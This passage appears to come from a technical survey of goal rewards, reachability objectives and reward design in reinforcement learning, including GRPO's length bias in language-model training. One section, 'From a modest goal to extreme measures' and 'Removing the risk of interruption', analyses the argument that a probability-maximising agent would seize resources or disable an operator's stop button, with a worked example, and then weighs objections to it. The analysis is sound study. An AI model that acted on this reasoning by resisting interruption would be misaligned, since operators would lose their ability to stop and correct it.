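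A reward can rank goals above background states and background states above obstacles and still lead to a bad policy. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 rewards with this order for a small grid world with a lava pit, and 90.5% of them led to dominated policies. For example, suppose the reward is −1 for lava, −0.9 for each background step and 0 for the goal, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Wandering forever is then worth −9, so stepping into the lava has a higher return than a long walk.

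A tiered reward rules out unnecessary delay. Going now dominates waiting for 1,000 steps, and the careful climber on the staircase dominates the reckless one. But neither the careful climb nor the lift dominates the other, because the lift is faster but less safe. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $r_{\text{back}} = 0$ and $r_{\text{goal}} = 1$, the agent takes the lift if the reward for being trapped is −100 and the stairs if it is −200. Both rewards are tiered, so the designer still has to choose between safety and speed.

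### One choice under different rules

Suppose an agent can choose between two plans. Plan A succeeds with probability 0.99999 and costs 1,000,000. Plan B succeeds with probability 0.9999 and costs 10. The agent incurs these costs whether or not the plan succeeds. On average, Plan A fails 9 fewer times than Plan B in every 100,000 attempts.

| Rule | When the agent chooses the expensive plan |
|---|---|
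| Maximum probability of arrival | always |
| Maximum probability, then least cost | always |
| Penalty $D$ for failure | if $D$ is above about $1.1 \times 10^{10}$ |
| GUBS with $u(C) = e^{-0.1C}$ | if $K_g$ is above about 4,087 |
| Least cost with success probability at least $p_{\min}$ | only if $p_{\min}$ is above 0.9999 |

The threshold for the penalty follows from comparing the two expected costs:

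$$1{,}000{,}000 + 0.00001\,D < 10 + 0.0001\,D \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad D > \frac{999{,}990}{0.00009} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{10}.$$

Choosing the expensive plan therefore means accepting an extra cost of about 11 billion per failure prevented. That might be reasonable if the costs are in dollars and a failure would destroy a city, but not if a failure means missing a concert.

Under GUBS, a successful run has a utility of almost exactly $K_g$ with the expensive plan and $K_g + e^{-1}$ with the cheap plan. If the expensive plan cost a million times more, the threshold for $D$ would be about a million times higher, but the threshold for $K_g$ would stay the same. The bound in the previous section implies that, for any utility function with $\Delta = 1$, the agent chooses the expensive plan if $K_g$ is above 11,110, whatever the two plans cost. *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees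 in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Chanel and Watanabe, 2026) derives a formula for a goal reward large enough to guarantee a requested probability of success.

If the costs are measured in steps, neither plan dominates the other, so a tiered reward could favour either. With a discounted goal reward, the agent would choose the longer plan only if $1-\gamma$ were below about $9 \times 10^{-11}$.

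### From a modest goal to extreme measures

Some writers on AI safety argue that even a modest goal can lead a capable agent to take extreme measures. In his 2017 talk *Ensuring Smarter-than-Human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Nate Soares of MIRI used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Suppose the broom's objective is worth 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. Even when the cauldron looks full, the broom may be only 99.9% sure that it is, and pouring in more water may raise that probability slightly. The objective includes no penalty for flooding the workshop, so the broom keeps pouring.

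Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) about an AI whose goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips rather than as many as possible. The AI can never be completely certain that it has made the right number, so even this limited goal gives it a reason to keep counting and checking, and to acquire more resources for doing so.

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent maximises the probability of success, and its objective includes nothing else.
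2. No available policy makes success completely certain.
3. Some further measure would raise the probability, at a cost that the objective omits.
4. The agent can find this measure and carry it out.

The agent therefore prefers to take the measure, however small the gain and however large the cost. This reasoning is valid, and Freire and Delgado's agent goes to the bridge for the same reason. Crispino raises the same objection to putting probability first in planning, giving the examples of a traveller who leaves for the airport days before the flight, a student who spends every free hour studying for an exam, and an engineer who keeps an aircraft in maintenance for as long as possible.

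If a simple policy and an extreme one both reach the goal with probability 1, the agent is indifferent between them. But if the simple policy succeeds with probability $1 - 10^{-9}$ and the extreme one with probability $1 - 10^{-12}$, the agent strictly prefers the extreme one. A tie-breaking rule in favour of simple policies would no longer help, because there is no tie to break. Success is rarely certain in practice, so a strict preference is the more realistic case.

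The broom is uncertain in a different way from an agent that might fall into a dead end. In the MDPs discussed so far, the agent can see when it has reached the goal, and nothing it does afterwards can change its reward, so it has no reason to keep pouring. The broom can't be certain that the cauldron is full, and the cauldron might leak later. Soares's example therefore requires a goal that concerns the actual state of the cauldron, and some doubt about that state. An agent rewarded when a sensor first registers a full cauldron has no reason to continue after that, although it may take extreme measures beforehand to make sure the sensor registers one.

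The premises also don't imply that the extra measures are harmful or never end. The broom might raise its confidence most by looking into the cauldron again. In a finite MDP some policy has the highest probability of success, and that policy may take only modest measures. To conclude that a capable agent would seize resources or resist being switched off, we must also assume that doing so raises the probability of success more than harmless measures do.

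### Removing the risk of interruption

A small example shows how resisting interruption could raise the probability of success. An agent needs ten steps to reach the goal, and at every step something may end the run with probability 0.001. If it goes directly, it succeeds with probability

$$0.999^{10} \approx 0.9900.$$

Alternatively, it can spend five steps removing the source of the interruptions and then take its ten steps without risk. It then has to survive only the first five steps, so it succeeds with probability

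$$0.999^{5} \approx 0.9950.$$

An agent that maximises the probability of success removes the hazard first, even though this makes the task 50% longer. It would do this even if the risk were one in a billion per step, because five exposed steps are always safer than ten. If it couldn't influence the hazard, the same risk would only give it a reason to hurry, as a discount factor does.

A step cost can reverse the choice. Counting interrupted runs up to the point where they end, the direct plan takes 9.96 steps on average and the plan that removes the hazard takes 14.94. The longer plan has the higher value only if the step cost $c$ satisfies

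$$0.99501 - 0.99004 > c\,(14.94 - 9.96), \qquad \text{or} \qquad c < 0.001 \text{ approximately}.$$

A discount factor below 0.999 has the same effect, as does a deadline of 14 steps, which is too short to both remove the hazard and complete the task. But the threshold depends on the task. If reaching the goal takes 100 steps instead of ten, going directly succeeds with probability 0.905, and the step cost has to exceed about 0.0097 before the agent leaves the hazard alone.

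Whether the agent should remove the hazard depends on what the hazard is. If the interruptions come from a loose cable, the designer would probably want the agent to fix it. If they come from an operator who occasionally presses a stop button, the same five steps disable the operator's control over the agent. The transition probabilities and rewards can be identical in the two cases, so any rule that uses only these must treat both cases the same way.

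### Objections to the argument

One objection is that most agents lack the necessary abilities. A maze robot that can only move in four directions can't disable its stop button, and its designer can check this by listing its actions. For this robot, the fourth premise is false and the conclusion doesn't follow. This is a good reason not to worry about simple agents, but it doesn't apply to agents that can act in ways their designers haven't listed. The agent must also be able to detect the gain. An agent that estimates probabilities from a few thousand runs can't reliably distinguish 0.99999 from 0.9999, though one that can reason about how its environment works might not need those runs.

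Another objection is that real objectives include costs. With a finite exchange rate between probability and cost, an agent stops when the next gain in probability costs more than it is worth. This answers the claim that an agent will accept any cost for any gain, at least for costs that are part of the objective. In the interruption example, however, the step cost measures only time. If the agent could disable the stop button in one step instead of five, a step cost of 0.001 would no longer deter it, and the cost would have to be nearly nine times higher to do so.

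It is easy to leave a cost out of a model, and a rule that trades probability against cost can't then account for it. In an example from *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2024), a traveller at home at 11 am must be at the airport by 11 pm. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999, and leaving in two hours succeeds with probability 0.998. They suggest that suitable GUBS parameters could make either departure optimal. But their model charges 1 for each action and nothing for two extra hours at the airport, so leaving now costs no more and succeeds more often. GUBS therefore favours leaving now for every positive $K_g$.

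A designer could also have the agent accept any policy that is good enough, which Herbert Simon called "satisficing". For example, the agent might accept any policy that succeeds with probability at least 0.99. Both plans in the interruption example meet this threshold, so the agent has no reason to prefer either removing the hazard or leaving it alone. Bostrom makes this point about an AI that needs only a 95% chance of making its paperclips, since the plan that maximises the probability also meets that standard. Acceptable policies can have very different side effects.

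Adding a cost to minimise, as Roche and colleagues do, gives the agent a reason to prefer the shorter plan. With $p_{\min} = 0.99$, the direct plan is acceptable and its successful runs take 10 steps instead of 15. With $p_{\min} = 0.992$, the direct plan alone is no longer acceptable, so the agent has to remove the hazard in at least some runs. The designer can therefore avoid the strict preference for extreme measures by requiring a probability that modest policies can achieve, but has to know that probability in advance.

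## What learning algorithms do with tied policies

A learning algorithm settles on some behaviour even when its objective gives many policies the same value. The behaviour it learns depends on its initial estimates, the way it explores, the time limit on its runs and its update rule. Two agents can therefore act very differently even though both are optimal for the same objective.

### Searching before the first reward

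Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied how long an agent needs to find a goal by Q-learning. This method keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and behaves optimally afterwards. When the agent receives a reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it updates the estimate by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right],$$

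where the step size $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With discounting, $\gamma$ multiplies the maximum.

Earlier researchers had concluded that an agent without prior knowledge could need exponentially many steps unless they extended the algorithm. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), Koenig and Simmons showed that penalising every action or changing the initial value estimates is enough to avoid this. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman summarise the result for deterministic problems in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022). If all estimates start at 0, the learning time under a goal reward can grow exponentially with the number of states, while with a penalty of 1 per step, on the order of $|A||S|^2$ steps are enough.

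Suppose an agent on a staircase of 20 steps can climb one step or jump back to the bottom, where it can only climb. Under the goal reward, every update replaces a value of 0 with 0 until the agent first reaches the top, so it learns nothing from its failures. If it breaks ties at random, it needs $3 \cdot 2^{19} - 2$ moves on average to get there, or about 1.6 million. If it always breaks ties in favour of jumping back, it never reaches the top.

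Now let each step cost 1, and treat the estimates as costs. With $\alpha = 1$, the update is $Q(s,a) \leftarrow 1 + V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is the lowest estimate in $s'$. The agent always takes an action with the lowest estimate, $V(s)$, so each step changes the sum of all estimates by $1 + V(s') - V(s)$. These changes telescope. If the estimates start at 0 and no action leaves the agent where it is, then after $t$ steps

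$$\sum_{s,a} Q(s,a) = t + V(s_t).$$

When the agent reaches the goal, $V(s_t) = 0$, and the number of moves it has made equals the sum of the estimates. No estimate exceeds its true value, which is the fewest moves needed to reach the goal starting with that action. On the staircase, the true values for climbing are 20, 19, and so on down to 1, which add up to 210. The true value for jumping back is 21 from each of the 19 steps where it is possible, which adds 399. The agent therefore reaches the top within 609 moves, however it breaks ties. In general there are at most $|A||S|$ estimates, none above $|S|+1$, which gives the bound of order $|A||S|^2$.

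The penalty works because trying an action without success makes it look worse, so the agent turns to actions it has tried less. How much this helps depends on the problem. In a plain corridor, where a wrong move sets the agent back only one room, random wandering also finds the exit in a number of steps that grows with the square of the corridor's length.

Different initial values can have the same effect if the goal reward is discounted. Suppose every estimate starts at 1, which is the value of being at the goal, and each update sets $Q(s,a)$ to $\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The estimate for an action that makes no progress falls from 1 to $\gamma$, then to $\gamma^2$, and so on. Each estimate equals $\gamma$ raised to the corresponding cost estimate, so the search is identical and the bound of 609 steps still holds. Without discounting, every update replaces 1 with 1. The estimates are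 correct from the start, but they give the agent no more guidance than estimates of 0 did.

Some algorithms guide exploration without help from rewards. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied one that receives no rewards, only a description of the goal state. It learns a numerical representation of each state and steers towards states whose representations resemble the goal's. At first, almost all states have representations like the goal's. Training lowers the resemblance for states on unsuccessful paths, so the agent goes elsewhere, and raises it for states on a successful path. The same pattern appeared in a version without neural networks, so it doesn't depend on them.

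### Action gaps

Once an agent has found the goal, it still has to learn which actions lead there fastest. Sowerby and colleagues relate how hard this is to the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second-best. If the gap is small, small errors in the estimated values can reverse the order of the two actions.

They measured the gap in a chain of 60 states, with the start at one end and the goal at the other, where the agent can move left or right. The discount factor was 0.95. The smallest gap was about 0.0024 with a goal reward of 1, 0.0485 with a penalty of 1 per step, and 0.0509 with both. As they expected from these numbers, Q-learning learned faster with the penalty, with or without the goal reward, than with the goal reward alone.

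The gap in value between a right and a wrong move is smallest at the start, 59 steps from the goal, where a wrong move delays arrival by one step. Under the goal reward, the delay lowers the value from $\gamma^{59}$ to $\gamma^{60}$, a difference of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{59}$. Under the step penalty, the delay adds one more penalty at the end of the run, which is worth $\gamma^{59}$ when discounted to the start. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the first gap approaches 0 and the second approaches 1.

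| Discount factor | Gap with goal reward | Gap with step penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0024 | 0.0485 |
| 0.99 | 0.0055 | 0.553 |
| 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.943 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

For every discount factor below 1 in the table, the direct route is the only optimal one, and an agent with enough data will find it, though it may learn slowly if the problem is difficult. Without discounting, the gap under the goal reward is exactly 0, so more data can't help. A larger reward can't help either, because it only multiplies the gap. Sowerby and colleagues limit all rewards to the range from −1 to 1 because a designer could otherwise widen any positive gap by scaling the rewards.

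Rewards with the same optimal policy can also differ greatly in how fast an agent learns from them. For a small grid world with a lava pit, Sowerby and colleagues drew about 10 million random reward functions and found 5,000 that made their intended policy optimal. Among those 5,000, the number of steps at which the learner preferred the intended action varied widely. They also found that rewarding subgoals sometimes slowed learning. When they made every third state in the chain a subgoal by lowering its penalty from 1 to 0.7, the agent learned more slowly than with only a step penalty and a reward at the goal.

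### When better estimates make behaviour worse

In the problem with the actions Go, Try and Wait, an undiscounted goal reward makes all three optimal values equal to 1. Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with estimates of 0, breaks ties at random and uses $\alpha = 1$. Until it first reaches the goal, all estimates stay at 0 and it picks each action with probability $1/3$, so at each step it reaches the goal by Go with probability $1/3$ and by Try with probability $1/6$. The first action to succeed is therefore Go with probability $2/3$ and Try with probability $1/3$.

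That action now has an estimate of 1 and the others still have 0, so a greedy agent repeats it in every later run. If the action is Try, a failure doesn't change the estimate, because the agent is still in $s$, where the best estimate is 1, and the update replaces 1 with 1. The agent then needs two steps per run on average, although Go would take one. With a step cost, a few experiments with Go would make it switch.

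Under the goal reward, further exploration has the opposite effect. An agent that has settled on Go and occasionally tries the other two actions soon gives them an estimate of 1 as well, because waiting leads back to a state worth 1. Its estimates are now all correct, but it no longer has a reason to prefer Go. If it breaks ties at random, its average run lengthens from one step to two. If it breaks them in favour of Wait, it never reaches the goal again.

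A time limit on runs can accidentally restore a preference among tied actions. Suppose the designer stops long runs to save time, and the agent can't see the clock. If the learning program records a stopped run as a failure worth 0, and one wait in a hundred coincides with the limit, the estimate for Wait settles near 0.99 and Go looks better. If the program instead treats the stop as an interruption and uses the value of the state where it happened, all three actions remain tied. Recording stopped runs as failures, which the designer may consider a software detail, therefore adds a rough deadline to the goal reward.

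### Quasar

Chang and Bansal's method for the reachability objective, Quasar, is Q-learning without rewards or discounting. It fixes the value of goal states at 1 and of dead ends at 0, starts all other estimates at 0, and updates them by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Chang and Bansal describe it as the first method guaranteed to converge for this objective without estimating the transition probabilities or translating the objective into rewards. It stores one table of $|S||A|$ estimates and another of visit counts, whereas storing all transition probabilities may take $|S|^2|A|$ numbers.

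The guarantee requires that there be no end component outside the terminal states. The Bellman operator is then a contraction, for the same reason as in SSP problems where every policy is proper. The weight of a state $s$ is the longest expected time $T_s$ to the goal or a dead end, and each exact application multiplies the largest weighted error by at most

$$\beta = 1 - \frac{1}{\max_s T_s}.$$

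Without Wait, the slowest policy in the three-action problem takes Try at every step and needs two steps on average, so $\beta = 1/2$. On the staircase with the careful and the reckless climb, the slowest policy needs about 2.1 million steps on average, so $\beta$ differs from 1 by less than one part in two million. Convergence is certain in both cases, but the bound allows it to be extremely slow on the staircase.

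Quasar can't apply the operator exactly, because it samples only one next state at a time. Each update equals an exact step plus an error that is zero on average. Chang and Bansal show that these errors cancel in the long run if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often and the step sizes for each pair have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. Setting $\alpha = 1/N$, where $N$ is the number of visits to the pair, satisfies the step-size condition. The estimates then converge to the true probabilities with probability one, and after some finite time every greedy policy is optimal, however it breaks ties.

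"Optimal" here means only that no policy has a higher probability of arrival. On the staircase, the estimates for the careful and the reckless climb both converge to 1. During training, one estimate may be slightly higher, perhaps because an early failure still lowers the other's average, but this difference comes from the order of the samples, not the objective. A designer who stops training and uses the greedy policy could therefore get either the careful or the reckless climb.

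Chang and Bansal tested Quasar on nine standard problems from software and protocol verification, three of which needed their end components collapsed first. They ran a basic version, which updates estimates during the run, and Quasar-BR, which waits until the run ends and makes the same updates in reverse order. The order matters because $\alpha = 1$ on a first visit, so the update copies the value of the next state. In reverse order, a single successful run copies the goal's value of 1 back to the start, whereas in forward order the 1 moves back one state per run and each estimate also has to average out the zeros it copied earlier.

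On a problem whose goal was 76 steps from the start, the basic version still had an error of 1.0 after 280 million samples, even though every run had reached the goal. Quasar-BR brought the error below 0.01 with 215 samples. It converged on all nine problems within the 36-hour limit. The earlier method Staged-PAC, which estimates transition probabilities, kept its error below 0.01 on only two of them. It needed 28 million samples for one and 930 million for the other, compared with 5 and 7 for Quasar-BR.

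These margins overstate how much Quasar-BR had learned about the problems. The error is measured only at the start state, and in six of the nine problems the correct value there is 1, an estimate that one successful run is enough to produce. In a seventh, the correct value is about 0.00002, so an estimate of 0 is already within 0.01 of it. The other two have correct values of 0.551 and 0.5, and Quasar-BR needed about 10,000 and 10 million samples on them, respectively. It still did better than Staged-PAC, which never kept its error below 0.01 on either. The results don't measure how quickly the learned policies reach the goal, because the objective doesn't depend on speed.

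### What regret and sample bounds require

For SSP problems with costs, researchers usually measure a learner by its regret. This is the total cost it incurs over $K$ runs, minus the expected cost of following the best proper policy in all of them:

$$R_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\text{cost of run } k) - K \cdot \min_{\pi \text{ proper}} V^\pi(s_{\text{init}}).$$

A run ends only at the goal, and Cohen and colleagues define the regret as infinite if some run never ends. The learner knows the costs but not the transition probabilities, so it may start with an improper policy. It therefore can't keep the same policy for a whole run, although learners in problems with a fixed deadline usually do. Cohen and colleagues' algorithms compute a new policy whenever the agent reaches a state where it has not yet tried the planned action often enough.

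A minimum step cost $c_{\min} > 0$ makes this analysis much easier. A total cost of $C$ then implies that the learner has taken at most $C/c_{\min}$ steps, so any bound on cost is also a bound on time. But when $c_{\min}$ is small, the bound on time is weak. In the first algorithm of Cohen and colleagues, the number of trials after which an action counts as known is

$$\frac{5000\,B_\star^2\,|S|}{c_{\min}^2}$$

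times a logarithmic factor, where $B_\star$ is an upper bound on the best proper policy's expected cost from any state. With 20 states and $B_\star = 10$, the fraction is 10 million if $c_{\min} = 1$ and a billion if $c_{\min} = 0.1$. No one would collect that much data in practice, but the formula shows how the guarantee deteriorates as waiting becomes cheaper.

An earlier algorithm, UC-SSP, had a regret bound proportional to $\sqrt{K/c_{\min}}$. The second algorithm of Cohen and colleagues uses tighter estimates of uncertainty, which move $c_{\min}$ into a term that depends on $K$ only through logarithms. The main term of its regret bound is $B_\star |S| \sqrt{|A|K}$. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below a constant times $B_\star\sqrt{|S||A|K}$, which left a gap of a factor of $\sqrt{|S|}$ between the two bounds.

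Later algorithms closed this gap by planning with optimistic estimates. OPSRL-SSP, which Xu and colleagues published in November 2026, is the first to do so by posterior sampling, a method that draws possible transition probabilities at random in proportion to how well they fit the data. For each action it draws several candidates and plans with the one that predicts the lowest cost. It also adds imaginary observations in which the action leads to an artificial state with a cost of $-2B_\star$. Actions with little data therefore look cheap, as untried actions did on the staircase when estimates started at 0 and each step cost 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

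$$B_\star\sqrt{|S||A|K} + B_\star|S|^2|A|.$$

The bound requires a proper policy, the infinite-cost condition of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, a positive $c_{\min}$ and a known value for $B_\star$. Its first term matches the lower bound, but exceeds the second term only when $K$ is more than $|S|^3|A|$, which is 16,000 runs for 20 states and two actions. In experiments of 5,000 runs on random problems and grid worlds, OPSRL-SSP did about as well as the best earlier methods and better than a simple form of Q-learning.

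If some steps have zero cost, these algorithms plan with slightly raised costs. Cohen and colleagues use a minimum cost per step of $|S|^2|A|/K$, which is 0.08 for 20 states, two actions and 10,000 runs. The algorithm then plans for the shortest of the routes that have zero cost in the original problem, but this choice doesn't lower its regret in the original costs. If every step has zero cost, any learner that completes all its runs has zero regret, however many steps each run takes.

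Sample bounds describe how much data a learner needs before it can return one good policy. In a 2021 paper at a conference on algorithmic learning theory, Tarbouriech and colleagues assume a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state. They point out that low regret isn't enough to guarantee a good policy at the end. A learner with low regret may change its policy several times within a run, and none of these policies has to be proper, so it may have no single policy to return.

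When every step has a positive cost, the main term of their bound for a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal cost is

$$\frac{B_\star^3\,\Gamma\,|S||A|}{c_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states to which a single action can lead. The ratio $B_\star/c_{\min}$ limits how long an optimal run can take on average, much as $1/(1-\gamma)$ does in a discounted problem. Tarbouriech and colleagues suspect that some dependence on this ratio is unavoidable, but they didn't prove it. When some steps are free, the main term grows with $1/\varepsilon^3$ instead. Halving the permitted error then requires eight times as many samples instead of four, and the guarantee covers only policies that aren't too slow. The less a step costs, the longer a near-optimal run may be, and the more an error in the estimated probabilities can accumulate along the way.

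### Search length in PolarZero

In *PolarZero*, Hong, Rini and Barletta (2025) trained an agent without a step cost to design matrices of zeros and ones for error-correcting codes. The agent builds each matrix row by row, adding a single 1 at each step. If a row doesn't meet the requirements, the program clears it and the agent starts the row again. A run ends when the matrix is complete or after 250 steps.

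For matrices with 16 rows, runs averaged about 240 steps without a step penalty, about 60 with a penalty of 0.1 per step, and nearly the same with a penalty of 1. The higher penalty probably couldn't shorten runs much further, because about 60 steps is close to the minimum. A finished matrix of this size has 85 ones, and the program fills in the 16 in the last row and a few others beforehand, which leaves somewhat fewer than 69 for the agent to place. Most of the steps in the longer runs must have gone into rows that the program later cleared.

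Besides the reward for reaching the goal, PolarZero's agent earns 10 points for each valid row and up to 3,700 for a matrix that allows fast decoding, so it might have used the extra steps to find better matrices. But a well-trained agent would have kept taking those 180 steps, despite a penalty of 0.1 points each, if they had been worth more than 18 points in total. By Hong and colleagues' formula, the best matrix they found without fixing several rows in advance earns over 3,000 points, so 18 points is a small difference. The agent was therefore nearly indifferent to the extra steps, and a very small penalty was enough to remove them.

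Indifference alone doesn't explain why the runs drifted towards the limit rather than some other length. One possible reason is that there are many more ways to waste steps than to avoid wasting them, so an agent without a preference will usually take a long time. Hong and colleagues introduced the cost mainly to save training time, and they warn that too high a cost could make the agent finish quickly with a worse matrix.

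### Answer length in language models

Developers often train language models to reason with a reward that depends only on the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines this reward as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning. This is a goal reward in which each token is a step. Two equally accurate models have the same expected reward, even if one's responses are ten times as long.

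The usual training methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, without estimating the value of each. A simple version makes every action in a run more likely in proportion to the run's reward. Suppose an agent chooses between two roads that both always lead to the goal, starting with a probability of $1/2$ for each. The first run earns a reward of 1. With the standard formula and a step size of 1, this raises the probability of taking the same road again to 0.62, and a second run on that road raises it to 0.71. Neither road has an advantage on average, but early luck can tip the agent strongly towards one of them. If the method first subtracts the average reward, which is also 1, the objective is the same but the probabilities never change.

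A widely used method for language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does subtract an average. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) gives the formula. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If all the answers in a group are correct, the numerator of every advantage $\hat A_i$ is zero, so the group provides no signal to change the policy, including the length of its answers. If some are wrong, each token in an answer of $|o_i|$ tokens gets a weight of $\hat A_i/|o_i|$. For example, a group of four could have two correct answers, one short and one long, and two wrong answers, also one short and one long.

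| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 1 | +1 | +0.0100 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | 1 | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 0 | −1 | −0.0100 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | 0 | −1 | −0.0025 |

The two correct answers have equal rewards, but each token of the shorter one is reinforced four times as strongly. Each token of the long wrong answer is penalized only a quarter as strongly as each token of the short wrong one. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) concludes that GRPO favours short answers when the model is right and long ones when it is wrong. In a related comparison, a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers. The paper warns against treating longer outputs as a sign that a model is learning to reason.

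This is a bias in the algorithm, because the objective treats all correct answers alike. Whether the bias makes answers longer or shorter overall depends on how length and correctness are related in the model's own output. In the table, for example, the weights of the two short answers cancel, as do those of the two long ones. The simplified update in the 2025 paper that defines the reward doesn't divide by length, so it doesn't have this bias.

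The clearest evidence that the update rule affects length comes from *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026). The paper compares two methods, differing only in the loss function, for training Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text. The model's answers became longer during training under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, a related method that adjusts whole answers instead of single tokens. If the reward had favoured a particular length, answers should have moved towards it under both methods. The paper traces the shortening to GSPO's formula and removes the bias by multiplying each answer's contribution by its length.

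Chance also affects how long a trained model's answers are. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares GRPO with a method that divides credit among tokens differently. Five MiniCPM models trained with GRPO, each with a different random seed for the training data, wrote answers that averaged between 652 and 2,264 tokens, so the seed alone changed the length by a factor of more than three. With the other method, the averages were between 2,812 and 4,066 tokens.

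These models weren't equally accurate, however, so they aren't tied policies that differ only in length. The new method improved accuracy most for the two seeds with the shortest GRPO answers, which suggests that those answers may have been too short to solve some problems. Across the five seeds, the correlation between the gain in accuracy and the increase in length was 0.65, which isn't statistically significant for so few runs. The researchers say that separating the two effects would require a comparison at equal length. On problems that the GRPO models already solved more than three quarters of the time, accuracy barely changed, so any extra tokens there brought almost no benefit.

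An experimenter can test whether the reward is indifferent to answer length by adding a slight preference for short answers and seeing whether accuracy falls. In the earlier discounting experiment on school-level mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B's answers became about a fifth shorter with no loss of accuracy, so the extra tokens had made no measurable difference to the original reward. The experiment doesn't show why the undiscounted model wrote longer answers. Its answers may already have been long before training, or the update rule may have made them longer. Finding out would require changing the starting model or the update rule while keeping the reward fixed.

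## Whether the tie is a gap in the specification

A designer who rewards an agent only for reaching the goal lets it follow any policy that is certain to reach the goal, including policies the designer would reject. Whether this makes the objective faulty depends on what the designer wants and what else influences the agent.

### Three premises and three cases

The argument that the tie is a specification gap has three premises:

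1. The goal reward gives policies A and B the same value.
2. The designer prefers A to B.
3. Nothing else in training or deployment favours A.

The conclusion is that the agent may end up following B. Whether this is likely depends on how the agent resolves ties, which the premises don't specify.

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a house. The direct route takes 10 steps and knocks over a vase, and the detour around the vase takes 12. The robot can also wait before it sets off. The table gives the value of four policies under the goal reward alone, with a step cost of 0.001, and with a further penalty of 0.3 for breaking the vase.

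| Policy | Goal reward | With step cost | With step cost and vase charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the vase | 1 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| Past the vase, breaking it | 1 | 0.990 | 0.690 |
| Wait 1,000 steps, then go around | 1 | −0.012 | −0.012 |
| Wait forever | 0 | $-\infty$ | $-\infty$ |

If someone needs the parcel today, the late delivery satisfies the first two premises, but the third may still fail. If the robot's battery lasts only 500 steps, a robot that waits 1,000 steps never arrives, so the goal reward gives this policy a value of 0. The battery limit then acts as a deadline, even though it isn't written into the reward.

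The broken vase also satisfies the first two premises. Under the goal reward alone, breaking the vase and leaving it intact are tied. The step cost that prevents late delivery makes the robot prefer to break the vase, because doing so saves two steps. A designer who adds one missing consideration can therefore turn a tie over another into a preference for the wrong policy.

Only the finite delays are a gap in the specification. Endless postponement doesn't satisfy the first premise, because waiting forever has a value of 0, so under the goal reward it is already worse than every policy that arrives. The robot may still wait forever if it chooses arbitrarily among greedy actions, but that is a fault in how it turns values into actions. Collapsing end components or breaking ties differently would fix it without changing the reward.

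### Tasks as sets of acceptable policies

To say exactly when an objective matches a designer's wishes, we need a description of those wishes that isn't itself a reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) offer several. The simplest defines the task as a set of acceptable policies, chosen from the deterministic stationary ones. A reward expresses the task if, from the start state, every acceptable policy has the optimal value and every other deterministic stationary policy has a lower one.

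Under the goal reward, a policy's value is its probability of reaching the goal. If some policy is certain to arrive, the goal reward therefore expresses exactly one task, in which the acceptable policies are exactly the policies that are certain to arrive. For a designer who intends this task, an objective that broke the tie between these policies would be wrong. For a designer who accepts only some of these policies, the goal reward is too permissive.

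In the problem with the actions Go, Try and Wait, the goal reward expresses the task with the acceptable set {Go, Try}. A step cost expresses the task {Go}, which the goal reward doesn't. A designer might also accept both Go and Try but prefer Go. Abel and colleagues have a looser definition for such cases, which lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy. A step cost of 1 gives Go a value of −1, Try −2 and Wait $-\infty$, so it expresses {Go, Try} in this looser sense. Designers who will accept some delay therefore rarely need an exact tie.

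If the agent discounts its rewards, an exact tie takes some effort to produce. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 paid as the agent makes its successful move, each failed Try delays the reward by a step and lowers its value by 0.1. The designer can restore the tie between Go and Try by paying 0.1 for each failed Try and nothing for Wait, since

$$V = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12\,(0.1 + 0.9V) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V = 1.$$

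But if Try could never succeed, the discounted rewards would still add up to $0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + \dots = 1$, so an agent that never reached the goal would tie with one that reached it at once. This agrees with the theorem of Alur and colleagues that no discounted reward expresses the reachability objective for all transition probabilities.

Some tasks have no suitable reward at all. Suppose a robot passes two doors in turn and must leave exactly one of them open, and the state doesn't record what it did at the first door. Its total reward is one part for the first door plus another for the second. If $J$ is the value of a policy, then

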